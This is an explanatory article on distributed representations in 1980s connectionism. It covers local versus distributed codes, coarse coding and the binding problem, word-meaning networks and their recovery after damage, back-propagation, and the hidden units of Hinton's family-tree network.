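# Distributed representations in connectionism, and why trained networks lack hand-designed modules

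## Local and distributed codes in the networks of the 1980s

Connectionism is an approach in cognitive science and artificial intelligence that explains perception, memory and thought through the joint activity of many simple computing elements linked by connections of varying strength. It took its modern form in the early 1980s, largely through the work of David Rumelhart, James McClelland, Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Smolensky. One of its central ideas is the distributed representation, which represents each thing as a pattern over many elements, with each element taking part in the patterns for many things. The more obvious alternative, a local representation, gives each thing its own element.

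The difference matters to anyone studying how a network works. In a local code, one can point to the element for "grandmother", whereas a distributed code represents her by a pattern across many elements. If training produced that pattern, nobody can say before examining the network what a given element contributes, or whether the network contains anything like the named variables and separate routines of an ordinary computer program.

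### A network of eight units

A network consists of connected units. Each unit has a number called its activation, and each connection has a number called its weight. The weights hold everything the network has learned. A unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of its connection and adds up the results. In the simplest models, that sum becomes the unit's new activation. More often, the unit first applies a threshold or an S-shaped function to the sum.

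*Parallel Distributed Processing* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986), the two-volume work usually known as PDP, includes an example small enough to check by hand. Four units represent the sight of an object, four more represent its smell, and every visual unit connects to every smell unit. The network must produce the right smell pattern from the visual pattern.

| Object | Visual units 1 to 4 | Smell units 1 to 4 |
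|---|---|---|
| Rose | +1, −1, −1, +1 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
| Steak | −1, +1, −1, +1 | −1, +1, +1, −1 |

A learning rule that descends from the psychologist Donald Hebb makes each weight proportional to the product of the two activations at its ends. For the rose alone this gives sixteen weights of +0.25 or −0.25, and the steak alone needs a different sixteen. One can simply add the two sets together, and the sums still produce both smells. Writing a₁ to a₄ for the visual activations and s₁ to s₄ for the smells, the combined network computes:

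s₁ = ½(a₃ − a₄)  
s₂ = ½(a₂ − a₁)  
s₃ = ½(a₄ − a₃)  
s₄ = ½(a₁ − a₂)

Adding the two sets of weights works because the visual patterns are uncorrelated. Their entry-by-entry products sum to zero, so neither pattern has any effect through the other's weights. With correlated patterns this simple rule fails, and modellers need better ones. Half of the sixteen combined weights are zero because the values for the two objects cancel. The connection from the first visual unit to the first smell unit, for example, needs −0.25 for the rose and +0.25 for the steak. The finished network therefore has no connection there, although each object on its own requires one.

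The modellers chose every pattern in this example. If a further row of units, called a hidden layer, sits between the visual units and the smell units, the training data fix the values only at the two ends. Smolensky, in *Proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), stressed that nothing specifies the hidden units' values, even during training. Back-propagation computes how the error changes with each weight, so gradient descent can adjust all the weights at once, including those of the hidden layer. Training therefore produces the hidden layer's code, and researchers have to discover what it means.

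### Two senses of "distributed"

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart define the two codes much as above in *Distributed Representations*, the third chapter of the first PDP volume. They concede that local codes are easier to understand, because the structure of the physical network mirrors the structure of the knowledge in it. In the second chapter's slightly different wording, the units of a distributed code stand for small, feature-like entities, and only the whole pattern stands for a concept. A single unit may still have a meaning of its own under that wording, such as "has fur", but it need not under the third chapter's.

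In 1991, the philosopher Tim van Gelder distinguished two properties that people had confused with each other, according to LibreTexts' textbook chapter *Local versus Distributed Representations*. A code is extended if it uses many units for each item. It is superposed if different items use the same units, or if different associations use the same weights.

A code can spread each concept over several units without any two concepts sharing a unit. Feldman (1986) described such a code in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, in answer to an argument about dying neurons. About 100,000 neurons die in a human brain each day, so a brain with one neuron per concept should lose concepts at random. Feldman replied that the brain could dedicate three or five units to each concept, some distance apart, and he put the chance of losing two of them in a lifetime at about one in ten million.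 This code is extended, which protects concepts from damage, but each unit still has exactly one meaning, which a researcher could find by recording from it. Networks are hard to read when concepts share units.

Van Gelder considered sharing essential to distributed representation. His doctoral thesis, *Distributed Representation* (1989), defines distribution as the representation of many contents over the same space, and he later accepted that distribution comes in degrees. The definition is useful here, but it distinguishes connectionism from its rivals less cleanly than he hoped. As LibreTexts notes, older theories that describe each concept by a list of features also use the same feature for many concepts.

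The word "superposition" now also has a narrower meaning. Researchers who study the internals of trained networks use it for a layer that stores more features than it has dimensions, in directions that cannot all be at right angles. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) discusses how that idea relates to the classic one. The rose and steak network is superposed only in van Gelder's sense. Both objects use the same units and weights, but the network has four dimensions for only two patterns, and those patterns are at right angles.

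### Programs and hand-wired networks

Connectionists were arguing primarily against the idea that the mind works like a computer program. In ordinary computing, information is stored in records with fields, and a bit's location determines what it refers to (Kanerva, 1997). Rogers and McClelland (2014), in *Parallel Distributed Processing at 25*, illustrate the corresponding style of psychological theory with a short program for the English past tense. The program takes a verb X, retrieves its sounds, adds the past-tense ending and adjusts that ending to fit the verb's last sound. X is a variable that can hold any verb, including one that nobody has heard before, and the rule treats all verbs alike.

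Verbs such as "keep" and "say" are a problem for a theory with one rule and one list of exceptions. "Kept" and "said" have regular endings and differ from the regular form only in the vowel, but the theory has to list them as exceptions, so its rule doesn't explain their endings. The PDP alternative had one pool of units for the sounds of the root and another for the sounds of the past tense, with learned connections between them. It produced regular endings for invented verbs, and at one stage of training it made errors like "camed", as young children do, although no part of it contained the rule. Whether or not it was a good model of children, it showed that rule-like behaviour is weak evidence for a rule, or for a variable X, inside the system.

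Distributed codes also contrasted with the local codes used by other connectionists. The term "connectionist models" came from the University of Rochester. McClelland (1988) credits it to Jerome Feldman's work of 1981 and to a 1982 paper by Feldman and Ballard. The Rochester group often built networks with one unit per concept and wired them by hand. Feldman gives an example, after Lokendra Shastri, of a memory for foods that helps in choosing a wine. It has separate units for ham, taste and salty. A linking unit joins the three and becomes active when two of its three lines are active, so activating "ham" and "taste" causes it to turn on "salty". Feldman thought such networks attracted some scientists because everything in them is explicit, and that others rejected them for the same reason.

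He did not believe in the pure form of the scheme either. The visual system is sensitive to at least six properties at each point of the image, including orientation, hue and depth. If each property has ten distinguishable values, one unit per combination would require a million units per point. A million points would then require 10¹² units, about ten times the number of neurons he assumed for the whole brain. The opposite extreme was a code in which every unit of a system helps to represent every concept. He argued that such codes fail when two things are present together, because the patterns for "grandmother" and "White House" would overlap and corrupt each other. He settled on a compact code with a few units per concept. By then he thought the term "distributed representation" was no longer useful, since people applied it to everything from a whole-system code to one in which two units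 help to code a concept.

Hinton and colleagues warned that designers who wire every connection by hand tend to feel they understand the network's behaviour, and that this feeling is often an illusion because the behaviour depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences. They also doubted that a local code could take in new concepts. In a network of a million units, each connected at random to ten thousand others, the chance that even one unit is connected to a particular set of six others is about one in a million, so a suitable spare unit for a new concept will almost never exist. A distributed code needs no spare unit because small changes to many weights make a new pattern stable, though the difficulty is then choosing a good pattern.

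Hinton and colleagues' other main argument for distributed representations was generalisation. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the weight changes alter the effects of the chimpanzee pattern, and therefore of any similar pattern, such as the one for gorillas. In a network with one unit per animal, the gorilla unit's connections stay the same, so the designer must add another process to produce generalisation, usually a spread of activation between related units. They admitted that this addition makes the two kinds of system hard to distinguish. The chief remaining difference is that the local network has a single unit for the concept, to which one can attach a name.

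### From the 1981 collection to the PDP volumes

Rumelhart and McClelland trace the idea of distributed memory from the psychologist Karl Lashley, who insisted in 1950 that the brain reserves no special cells for special memories, through James Anderson's models of the 1970s. They describe their own book as a descendant of *Parallel Models of Associative Memory*, which Hinton and Anderson edited in 1981. Hinton's chapter in that collection was titled *Implementing semantic networks in parallel hardware*, which suggests that he saw the new codes as a way to implement the old theories.

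In December 1981 Rumelhart, McClelland and Hinton agreed to write a book on network models, which they expected to take about six months. A discussion group met twice a week in San Diego through the first half of 1982 and settled on the name "parallel distributed processing" (PDP). Hinton then left for Carnegie-Mellon University and stopped helping to organise the project. His 1984 report *Distributed Representations* covers the same subject as the chapter of that title in the two-volume PDP book, published in 1986.

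### Modules and variables

At the start of the PDP chapter, Hinton and colleagues described distributed codes as one way of implementing semantic networks (graphs of concepts with labelled links) and production systems (collections of if-then rules), not as an alternative to them. They cautioned that the implementation brings effects of its own, such as recall from a partial or faulty description, and that the higher-level scheme may capture only the coarse features of what the network does. *Symbols Among the Neurons* (Touretzky and Hinton, 1985) had already described a working distributed network for symbolic inference.

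Van Gelder and Smolensky did not accept this modest reading. Van Gelder argued the opposite in *Why distributed representation is inherently non-symbolic* (1990). Smolensky, who held that a concept's pattern of activity varies with its context, thought that symbolic descriptions were only approximately true of networks.

Hinton and colleagues also saw no conflict between distributed representations and neurologists' good evidence that different parts of the brain do different jobs. They described distributed codes as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". In their view, a system still needs separate modules for very different kinds of content, such as mental images and sentence structures, and the distributed patterns occur inside those modules.

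The onion example also needs modules, because the network cannot hold chimpanzees and onions at once if they are alternative patterns over the same units. Hinton and colleagues therefore assigned one group of units to the agent, the one who does the liking, and another to the patient, the thing liked. Each group has a fixed role but can hold the pattern for any item.

The connectionists of 1986 rejected the sealed module of the symbolic tradition, which processes only its own inputs, but they did not claim that networks have no modules. Rogers and McClelland cite the finding that people identify a letter more accurately inside a familiar word than on its own. This result is hard to explain if the letter stage must finish before the word stage begins.

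A module, in the sense relevant to trained networks, is a group of units that does one job and is only weakly connected to the rest of the network. In the PDP chapter, the word has a looser meaning. The chapter's agent and patient groups do different jobs, but storing any fact changes the strength of connections between them. The designers also created these groups, and the disclaimer doesn't imply that training would produce such groups on its own.

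A clean variable is a part of a network's state that encodes one human-understandable quantity in every context, and that the network uses as that quantity. The X of the past-tense program is one by design. The "salty" unit in the wine network comes close, so when a critic complained that connectionist units correspond to nothing in particular, Goldsmith (1998) could describe local models as relatively transparent.

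In the eight-unit network, the first visual unit is +1 for the rose and −1 for the steak, so an observer could identify the object from that unit alone. The network, however, uses the difference between the first two visual units. If the first is set to zero, the two smell units that distinguish rose from steak still have the right sign, at half strength. The network therefore represents the distinction between rose and steak with a combination of units, and it might lose that distinction if it also stored a third object.

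Whether a unit has one meaning is thus a separate question from whether the network divides into parts. Units that each represent a single concept can be so densely connected that no group of them stands apart. The design that Hinton and colleagues proposed has clear divisions between groups, but the individual units within each group have no single meaning.

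## How overlapping units can encode things precisely

A unit that responds to many different things gives little information on its own about which of them is present. But a pattern of activation over many such units can be very precise, often more precise than a pattern over the same number of narrowly tuned units. Hinton and colleagues argued this in the PDP chapter using the simple example of a dot's position on a flat surface.

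### Locating a dot

Every unit in this example is either on or off. The accuracy of a code is the number of different patterns it produces as the dot moves a standard distance across the surface. One design that uses few units splits them into an X group and a Y group. Each X unit responds to one interval of horizontal position and each Y unit to one interval of vertical position, so a dot turns on one unit in each group. With 5,000 units per group, the code distinguishes 5,000 positions in each direction.

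The design fails when there are two dots, because dots at (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) turn on the same four units as dots at (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁). The code keeps all the coordinates but not which x goes with which y. This is an example of the binding problem, which arises whenever a system has to record which value goes with which object.

The same weakness appears with a single dot if the network has to respond to some combinations and not others. Suppose a response unit should turn on for a dot at (x₁, y₁) or (x₂, y₂), but not for one at (x₁, y₂) or (x₂, y₁). The unit turns on when its total input exceeds a threshold θ. Writing w(x₁) for the weight from the x₁ unit, and so on, the weights must satisfy:

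w(x₁) + w(y₁) > θ and w(x₂) + w(y₂) > θ  
w(x₁) + w(y₂) ≤ θ and w(x₂) + w(y₁) ≤ θ

Adding the two conditions on the first line shows that the four weights total more than 2θ, but adding those on the second shows that they total at most 2θ, so no set of weights can meet all the conditions.

An ordinary computer avoids the problem by storing each dot's two coordinates in one record. A network needs units that respond to conjunctions of a particular x and a particular y. The most direct solution is to divide the surface into small zones that do not overlap and give each zone its own unit. This local code handles both difficulties, but it needs many units. Ten thousand units make a grid of only 100 by 100, so the accuracy falls from 5,000 steps along each dimension to 100. In a space of k dimensions, n units allow only n^(1/k) steps along each dimension. Feldman's figure of a million units for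 ten values of each of six visual properties follows the same rule, with k = 6.

Most of those units are idle most of the time. A unit that is on half the time carries one bit of information. With a single dot on the 100-by-100 grid, each unit is on about one time in 10,000 and carries about 0.0015 bits.

### Larger zones and finer positions

Coarse coding makes the zones larger, so they overlap and each dot turns on many units. Suppose each of n units responds to a dot anywhere within a circle of radius r, and the centres of the circles lie at random over the surface. As a dot moves along a straight line, the pattern of active units changes whenever it enters or leaves a circle. The line crosses every circle whose centre lies within r of it, so the number of crossings is proportional to n·r.

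For example, take 1,000 circles of radius 0.1 spread over a square with sides of length 1. About a fifth of them have centres within 0.1 of a line across the square, so a dot moving along the line passes through about 200 circles, and the pattern of circles containing it changes about 400 times. A thousand separate zones would give about 32 positions along the same line. The figure of 400 slightly overstates the number of distinct patterns, because a dot that enters and leaves a circle without crossing any other boundary returns to its earlier pattern, but this rarely happens when the circles are dense.

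In k dimensions, the relevant centres lie inside a cylinder around the line. The cylinder's length is fixed and its cross-section has k − 1 dimensions, so the accuracy a follows the rule

a ∝ n·r^(k−1)

Doubling the radius in six dimensions multiplies the accuracy by 2⁵, or 32. The same formula explains why the local code performs poorly. Zones that fill a space without overlapping must shrink as their number grows, with r proportional to n^(−1/k), so accuracy is proportional to n^(1/k), the k-th root again. If zones can overlap, the designer can add units without making the zones smaller.

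The exponent k − 1 is zero in one dimension, so larger zones bring no gain there, as Hinton points out in *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*. His slides also include a small two-dimensional example. A grid of 30 by 30 fine cells would need 900 units in a local code. The example instead covers it with three coarser grids, each with cells three times as wide, and shifts the second grid diagonally by one fine cell and the third by two. Each coarse grid needs about 100 units, plus a few at the edges. A dot turns on one unit in each grid, and together the three units identify its fine cell exactly, so about 300 units can encode the same positions as 900 units in a local code. Hinton attributes the saving to the fact that each unit separates the positions that turn it on from those that don't, and a large zone has a longer boundary between them than a small one.

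Recording from one of the 1,000 circular units would reveal only whether the dot lay in a region covering about 3% of the square, which is a poor guide to the precision of the whole code. Units for complex features in the visual cortex often respond over large areas, and researchers often interpret this as a first step towards recognising a thing wherever it appears. Hinton and colleagues suggested that the large areas might instead help locate the feature accurately. Their argument means that broad tuning in single units is weak evidence that a network has discarded position, though it doesn't settle what the cortex does.

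### Where coarse coding breaks down

Overlapping circles can also encode two dots at once if the dots are far enough apart. Each circle covers a particular combination of x and y values, so distant dots turn on separate sets of circles, and exchanging the dots' y values would turn on different sets. If the dots are close, many circles contain both, and several arrangements of dots can produce the same pattern.

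Greater accuracy therefore reduces resolution, the code's ability to tell nearby features apart. Hinton and colleagues suggested, as a rule of thumb, making the zones about as wide as the usual distance between features present at the same time. Units that count the features in their zones, instead of just switching on, can handle a few close neighbours. Large zones lose their advantage if features are so dense that a local code would have half its units on. Such a code already uses its units fully, so enlarging the zones can only make it worse.

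A code must also have the right effects on other units. If each active unit adds its influence, nearby dots have similar effects because they share most of their units. Coarse coding therefore suits tasks in which the right response to one position is roughly the average of the right responses to its neighbours. This is nearly always true of space at a fine enough scale, and the scale at which it stops being true limits the useful size of a zone. Coarse coding is also pointless if the network must convert the pattern back into finely tuned units before using it. When one coarse code drives another, the coarseness tends to increase. This problem was still open in 1986, and the PDP chapter suggests that units within a layer probably need to inhibit one another to counteract it.

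### Conjunctions without a unit for each combination

The same method works for things that don't lie in a continuous space. Each unit then responds to a set of items instead of a region, and the code identifies an item as the one that belongs to all the active sets. The choice of sets matters. In a small example, strings start with *w* or *l*, continue with *i* or *e*, and end with *g* or *r*, and only *wig* and *leg* are words. One unit per letter gives every string a unique pattern, but no weights from those units can make a decision unit turn on only for the two words. The pairs *wi* and *le* have to count toward the decision while *we* and *li* do not, which is the same difficulty as with the two dots.

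A decision unit can recognize *wig* and *leg* using a unit for each word, or using units for the pairs *wi* and *le* together with the unit for *g*. If each of these last three units has a weight of 1 and the decision unit has a threshold of 1.5, both words produce a total of 2 and every other string produces at most 1. The pair units are also useful for more than one string, since the *wi* unit responds to both *wig* and *wir*.

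Conjunctive units, which respond to combinations of features, can show which features belong together without a separate unit for every combination. O'Reilly and Busby (2001) made this point in *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations*, in reply to the objection that the number of combinations grows too quickly. Their example has three colours, three shapes and scenes of two objects that differ in both. Six units for the separate colours and shapes cannot distinguish a red circle with a green square from a red square with a green circle. Adding one unit that responds to a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle resolves all nine such ambiguities, because it is on for exactly one scene in each confusable pair. An observer looking at that unit alone could not tell which of its three combinations was present, or even that the unit had anything to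 do with binding colours to shapes.

A person chose that unit's three combinations, so the example doesn't show whether training would find anything similar. O'Reilly and Busby therefore trained a network to answer questions about two objects on a 4-by-4 grid: what an object was, where it was, and how it related to the other. Each object was a pair of features out of eight, and the network had 200 hidden units. After training on about a quarter of the 62,400 possible inputs, the network answered about 95% of questions correctly for familiar objects in untrained locations. After training on about a tenth, it answered roughly 80% correctly. The error for two objects it had never seen levelled off at about 15%.

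Even 16 on-off units have 65,536 possible patterns, so it is not surprising that 200 units could represent 62,400 inputs. The network's success on new inputs is better evidence, because it rules out a lookup table of memorised scenes. Many hidden units responded to combinations of object, location and relationship, while others responded to a location whatever the object, or to object features whatever the location. The result also depended on the learning procedure, which combined error correction with Hebbian learning and competition between units. It generalised about twice as well as a purely error-driven alternative. The researchers did not think that such units solve the whole binding problem in the brain, because they believed the brain also needs attention to select one object or group of objects at a time.

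### From spelling to meaning

Overlapping codes suit spatial position because neighbouring positions need similar responses. Mapping a word's spelling to its meaning is the opposite case, since words that look alike, such as *cat* and *cot*, can mean unrelated things. It therefore seems natural to give each word its own unit. Hinton and colleagues chose this case because it appears to favour local codes most.

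Their network has three layers. The bottom layer represents letters in particular positions, and the top layer represents sememes, which are elements of meaning. Each unit in the middle layer responds to a set of words, such as all four-letter words beginning with *HE*. A word's letters must determine whether it belongs to a set, so "all words meaning *nice*" would not be allowed. A word-set unit sends input to the unit for every sememe that occurs in the meaning of any of its words. A sememe unit turns on only if it receives input from every active word-set unit.

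All the correct sememes come on, because the word itself belongs to every active set. The danger is that a wrong sememe also happens to receive support from all of them. Its probability depends on three quantities:

- p is the proportion of words whose meaning includes the sememe.
- w is the number of words in each set.
- u is the number of word-set units that each word turns on.

Consider a sememe that is not part of the meaning of *cat*. A set containing *cat* has w − 1 other words, and the chance that none of them has the sememe is (1 − p)^(w−1). The chance that at least one does, so that the unit wrongly supports the sememe, is 1 − (1 − p)^(w−1). If the sets are independent, the probability f that all u active units support it is

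f = (1 − (1 − p)^(w−1))^u

Suppose each word activates u = 5 units, each unit is shared by w = 5 words, and a word's meaning contains a given sememe with probability p = 0.1. Each active unit then supports a given wrong sememe with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 0.344, and the probability that all five do so is about 0.005. With u = 100, w = 200 and p = 0.01, each unit is much less reliable, supporting a given wrong sememe with probability 0.865, but the probability that all 100 do so is only about 5 in 10 million.

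The second design also uses fewer units for the same number of words. Each word belongs to u sets and each set contains w words, so there are w/u words for every word-set unit. This ratio is one in the first design and two in the second. The table adds two cases that show how quickly the scheme can fail.

| Active units per word (u) | Words per set (w) | Sememe frequency (p) | Words per unit (w/u) | Chance of a false sememe (f) |
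|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.0048 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.00000048 |
| 100 | 400 | 0.01 | 4 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.1 | 2 | almost 1 |

The chance applies to each sememe separately, so the number of false sememes also depends on the total number of sememes. If there were 1,000, a word in the first design would have about 100 true sememes and four false ones. In the second design, a false sememe would appear about once in 2,000 words.

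The formula assumes that every necessary connection exists. If some are missing, the sememe units need lower thresholds, which causes more errors. But the formula also underestimates what a network can do, because it leaves out adjustments to individual weights and interactions among the sememe units.

Overlap causes a similar problem in a memory that holds several items at once. Rosenfeld and Touretzky (1988), in *Coarse-Coded Symbol Memories and Their Properties*, analysed memories in which each symbol is an arbitrary set of units, and a symbol counts as present if all its units are on. Suppose A uses units 1 and 2, B uses units 3 and 4, and C uses units 2 and 3. Storing A and B turns on both of C's units, so C counts as present even though it was never stored. They called such an item a ghost. Inspecting the memory generally can't distinguish a ghost from a stored item, because all the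 units of both are on.

For random patterns of the best size, Rosenfeld and Touretzky found that the number of possible symbols is about 0.0086·e^(0.468·N/k), where N is the number of units, k is now the number of symbols stored at once, and the chance of any ghost is 1%. By that formula, 300 units can represent a vocabulary of more than 10,000 symbols if the memory holds ten at a time. If it must hold 15, the vocabulary falls to about 100, and a local code is better because it allows 300 symbols and produces no ghosts. They therefore recommended overlapping codes only for memories that hold a small fraction of their vocabulary at any moment.

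### Damage and relearning

Hinton and colleagues also trained a small network on the spelling task, with 30 letter units, 20 word-set units and 30 sememe units. It learned 20 three-letter words, each with a random meaning that included any given sememe with probability 0.2. After long training, the network produced the exact meaning 99.9% of the time. With one word per middle unit and p = 0.2, the formula gives a false-sememe rate of 7% for u = w = 5 and 24% for u = w = 10, so the trained network did much better than the simple scheme. Training adjusted its weights to the particular words, and connections among the sememe units could correct a slightly wrong meaning.

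The network had as many middle units as words, so the simulation doesn't show that a distributed code needs fewer units than a local one. Removing one middle unit typically caused a slight rise in errors on several words, whereas a local code would have lost one word entirely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced exactly the meaning of another word.

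Those 83 errors resemble deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain damage, in which a person shown the word *peach* may say "apricot". According to the PDP chapter, the damaged middle layer supplies an approximate meaning, which the connections among the sememe units then pull towards a similar but incorrect one. The loss is only partial because words share the middle layer, but the wrong answers are exact because of the sememe connections, so the errors are not evidence for distributed word units alone.

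In another test, the researchers added noise to every connection of the word-set units, and performance fell from 99.3% to 64.3%. (The starting figure was lower than 99.9% because they made the network respond faster.) When they retrained the network, it improved much faster than it had at the same level of performance during the original training. More surprisingly, performance also improved on words they left out of the retraining, even though words and meanings were paired at random and so these words had no systematic relation to the retrained ones.

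Retraining on some words helps the others because each word depends on all the weights, and retraining tends to remove the noise from every weight. If each word had a separate unit, retraining some would not help the rest, so Hinton and colleagues regarded the recovery as a sign of distributed representation. Stone and Jupp, in *Free-Lunch Learning*, later used network models to prove that this recovery necessarily follows from storing associations in a distributed way. *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* (1998) cautions that performance on omitted items can also improve through generalisation, which does not require the network to have learned those items before, and that earlier explanations had not adequately separated generalisation from the recovery of earlier learning.

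A modern reconstruction, cybertronai's *Grapheme-sememe synthetic word reading*, set half the weights of a 30–20–30 network to zero and retrained it on 18 of its 20 words. Accuracy partly recovered on the two words left out of retraining. This agrees with the original result, though two words are a very small test.

### Generalisation and interference

In the onion example, training the network on the fact that chimpanzees like onions also raises its estimate that gorillas do. The size of the effect depends on how many units the two patterns share. Suppose each ape's pattern has ten active units, six common to all apes and four specific to its species. An output unit adds up the weights from the active units to estimate whether the ape likes onions. All weights start at zero. To raise the estimate for chimpanzees to 1, the network adds 0.1 to the weight from each of the ten units in the chimpanzee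 pattern. The gorilla pattern shares six of those units, so the estimate for gorillas rises to 0.6 without any training on gorillas.

If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans do not like onions, it makes small corrections to the weights of whichever ape it is training on until all three facts are right. The weights from the shared units fall, those from the chimpanzees' own units rise, and the estimate for gorillas drops to about 0.27. If gibbons and orangutans had liked onions too, the estimate would have risen to about 0.82. The weights store the first fact partly as a fact about apes and partly as one about chimpanzees, and later facts shift the balance. Hinton and colleagues stressed that some part of the pattern has to be identical for all apes, not just similar, so that the network can attach knowledge to the type.

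If gorillas in fact detest onions, the same transfer is an error, usually called interference. A designer can eliminate it by making all the patterns uncorrelated, like those for the rose and steak, but then the network learns nothing about one item from another. If the patterns are random rather than exactly uncorrelated, a change that helps one item has small effects on the others, and these mostly cancel. A chapter in *Perspectives in Memory Research* lists interference between stored items, especially related ones, among the severe limitations of the early linear memories. In the worst case, new training can wipe out most of what a network learned before, which researchers call catastrophic interference.

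Overlap also makes remembering hard to distinguish from guessing. In the memories the PDP chapter describes, a partial description turns on some units, and the connections fill in the rest of a stable pattern. The pattern may be stable because the network stored it or because the weights for several other patterns happen to support it, and the finished pattern need not show which.

Whether overlap helps or harms thus depends on which items share units. Giving a new concept a random pattern would require large weight changes that disrupt existing knowledge, so its pattern should already have roughly the right effects. Hinton and colleagues considered finding good patterns equivalent to finding the underlying regularities of a subject, and they looked to learning procedures to do this.

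## How back-propagation forms hidden units in Hinton's family-tree network

In most early demonstrations of generalisation, the experimenter chose the patterns. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, wanted a network to form its own. He trained one on facts about two families, using inputs that did not show which people were alike, and then examined its hidden units. Back-propagation worked best of the learning procedures he had tried.

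### One step of back-propagation

In its simplest form, back-propagation trains a network whose units are arranged in layers, with every connection running from a lower layer to a higher one. It needs a set of training cases, each pairing an input with the desired output.

A step of learning begins with a forward pass. The modeller fixes the activations of the input units, and each unit j in the next layer adds up what it receives:

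xⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ·yᵢ

Here yᵢ is the activation of unit i in the layer below, and wⱼᵢ is the weight from unit i to unit j. A unit can also have a bias, which is a learned constant added to its total. An S-shaped function then turns the total into an activation between 0 and 1:

yⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−xⱼ))

Once the output units have their activations, the error E measures how far they are from the desired values dⱼ:

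E = ½ Σ (yⱼ − dⱼ)²

The sum covers every output unit in every training case. To find how E changes with each weight, the backward pass first computes an error signal δⱼ for each unit, which is the rate at which E changes with the unit's total input. For an output unit,

δⱼ = (yⱼ − dⱼ)·yⱼ(1 − yⱼ)

The first factor is the unit's own error, and yⱼ(1 − yⱼ) is the slope of the S-shaped curve at that point. A hidden unit, which has no desired value, affects the error only through the units it feeds, so its signal combines theirs:

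δᵢ = yᵢ(1 − yᵢ)·Σⱼ wⱼᵢ·δⱼ

The sum runs over every unit j that receives a connection from unit i. The computation starts at the output and works down one layer at a time, and the whole backward pass takes about as much work as the forward pass. Each weight then changes in proportion to the error signal at its upper end and the activation at its lower end:

Δwⱼᵢ = −ε·δⱼ·yᵢ

The learning rate ε sets the size of the step. Hinton added up these changes over all the training cases before altering any weight. He also added a fraction of the previous change to each new one, so that the weights changed faster when successive steps pointed the same way.

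For example, suppose a hidden unit with an activation of 0.5 feeds two output units, A with a weight of +2 and B with a weight of −1. A is at 0.6 and should be at 1, so its error signal is −0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4, or −0.096. B is at 0.4 and should be at 0, so its signal is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6, or +0.096. The hidden unit's signal is 0.5 × 0.5 × (2 × (−0.096) − 1 × 0.096), or −0.072. The minus sign means a higher total input to the hidden unit would reduce the error, so back-propagation increases the weights from its active inputs.

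This calculation doesn't depend on what A and B stand for. If A had to do with a person's nationality and B with a person's age, the hidden unit would still receive −0.072. The equation has no term that rewards or penalises a unit for having a single meaning, or that penalises it for serving several unrelated purposes, so a unit can do either if that happens to reduce the error.

### Why the starting weights are random

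Back-propagation is deterministic, so something has to make the hidden units differ from one another. If two units in the same layer have the same connections and start with the same incoming and outgoing weights, they have the same activation in every forward pass and the same error signal in every backward pass. Their weights therefore change by the same amounts, and the units stay identical however long training lasts. A layer of six such units could compute no more than a layer with one.

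Hinton therefore drew the starting weights at random between −0.3 and +0.3. Weights this small keep every unit's activation near 0.5, where the S-shaped curve is steepest and error signals pass through most strongly. Slight differences between units then grow, because a unit that helps a little with some distinction receives a different error signal than its neighbours do.

The random initial weights also influence which unit learns which feature. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their weights, leaves the network's outputs exactly the same, so the task doesn't favor either arrangement. A researcher who finds a nationality unit in one trained network therefore has no reason to expect one in the same position in another.

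### Two families and 104 questions

Hinton's two family trees have the same shape, with 12 English people in one and 12 Italian people in the other. In the table, an equals sign joins a married couple.

| Generation | English family | Italian family |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest | Christopher = Penelope, Andrew = Christine | Roberto = Maria, Pierro = Francesca |
| Middle | Margaret = Arthur, Victoria = James, Jennifer = Charles | Gina = Emilio, Lucia = Marco, Angela = Tomaso |
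| Youngest | Colin, Charlotte | Alfonso, Sophia |

In the English tree, Arthur and Victoria are the children of Christopher and Penelope, James and Jennifer are the children of Andrew and Christine, and Colin and Charlotte are the children of Victoria and James.

Each fact has the form (person 1, relationship, person 2). The network receives the first two terms and has to produce the third. For example, given "Colin" and "has-aunt", it should turn on the output units for both Jennifer and Margaret. The 12 relationships are father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece.

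The two trees supply answers to 104 such questions. Paccanaro and Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Relational Data using Linear Relational Embedding* gives the number of facts as 112. The number is higher because eight of the questions, those about the aunts and uncles of the youngest generation, have two answers each.

The network has five layers:

| Layer | Units | Receives connections from |
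|---|---|---|
| Input | 24 for person 1 and 12 for the relationship | – |
| First hidden layer | 6 for person 1 | The 24 person inputs only |
| | 6 for the relationship | The 12 relationship inputs only |
| Central layer | 12 | Both groups of 6 |
| Penultimate layer | 6 | The central layer |
| Output | 24 for person 2 | The penultimate layer |

The input and output codes are local, with one unit per person, so every pair of people is equally similar at the input. Hinton chose this code to make the problem hard. In real life, being male correlates with observable traits such as size and hairiness, and he wanted no such cues to suggest which features would be useful.

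Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 questions for 1,500 sweeps, changing the weights once at the end of each sweep. An output above 0.8 counted as fully on and one below 0.2 as fully off, because an activation of exactly 1 would need an infinite total input. After each change, he also reduced every weight by 0.2%, a technique called weight decay. A weight that did nothing to reduce the error would shrink to about 5% of its original size over 1,500 sweeps, so the weights that were still large at the end were those that helped reduce the error. Without weight decay, the network needed only 573 sweeps to reach negligible error. Hinton added it to make the weights easier to interpret, though he noted that it sometimes splits one function between two units.

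### What the person units encoded

After training, the network answered all 100 questions correctly. Hinton didn't find this surprising and was more interested in how the six person units represented the 24 people. Only one person input is on at a time, so a person unit's total input is the weight from that person plus the unit's bias. The 24 weights into a unit therefore show how the unit responds to each person, and Hinton could infer its role from a diagram of these weights.

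Unit 1 mainly separated the English from the Italians. Most of the other units did not encode nationality, so each English person had nearly the same pattern as the Italian in the same position in the other tree. Unit 2 encoded generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle one. Unit 6 encoded which branch of the family a person belonged to. None of these properties appeared in the input, and no one specified that generation was a useful feature or that it had three values.

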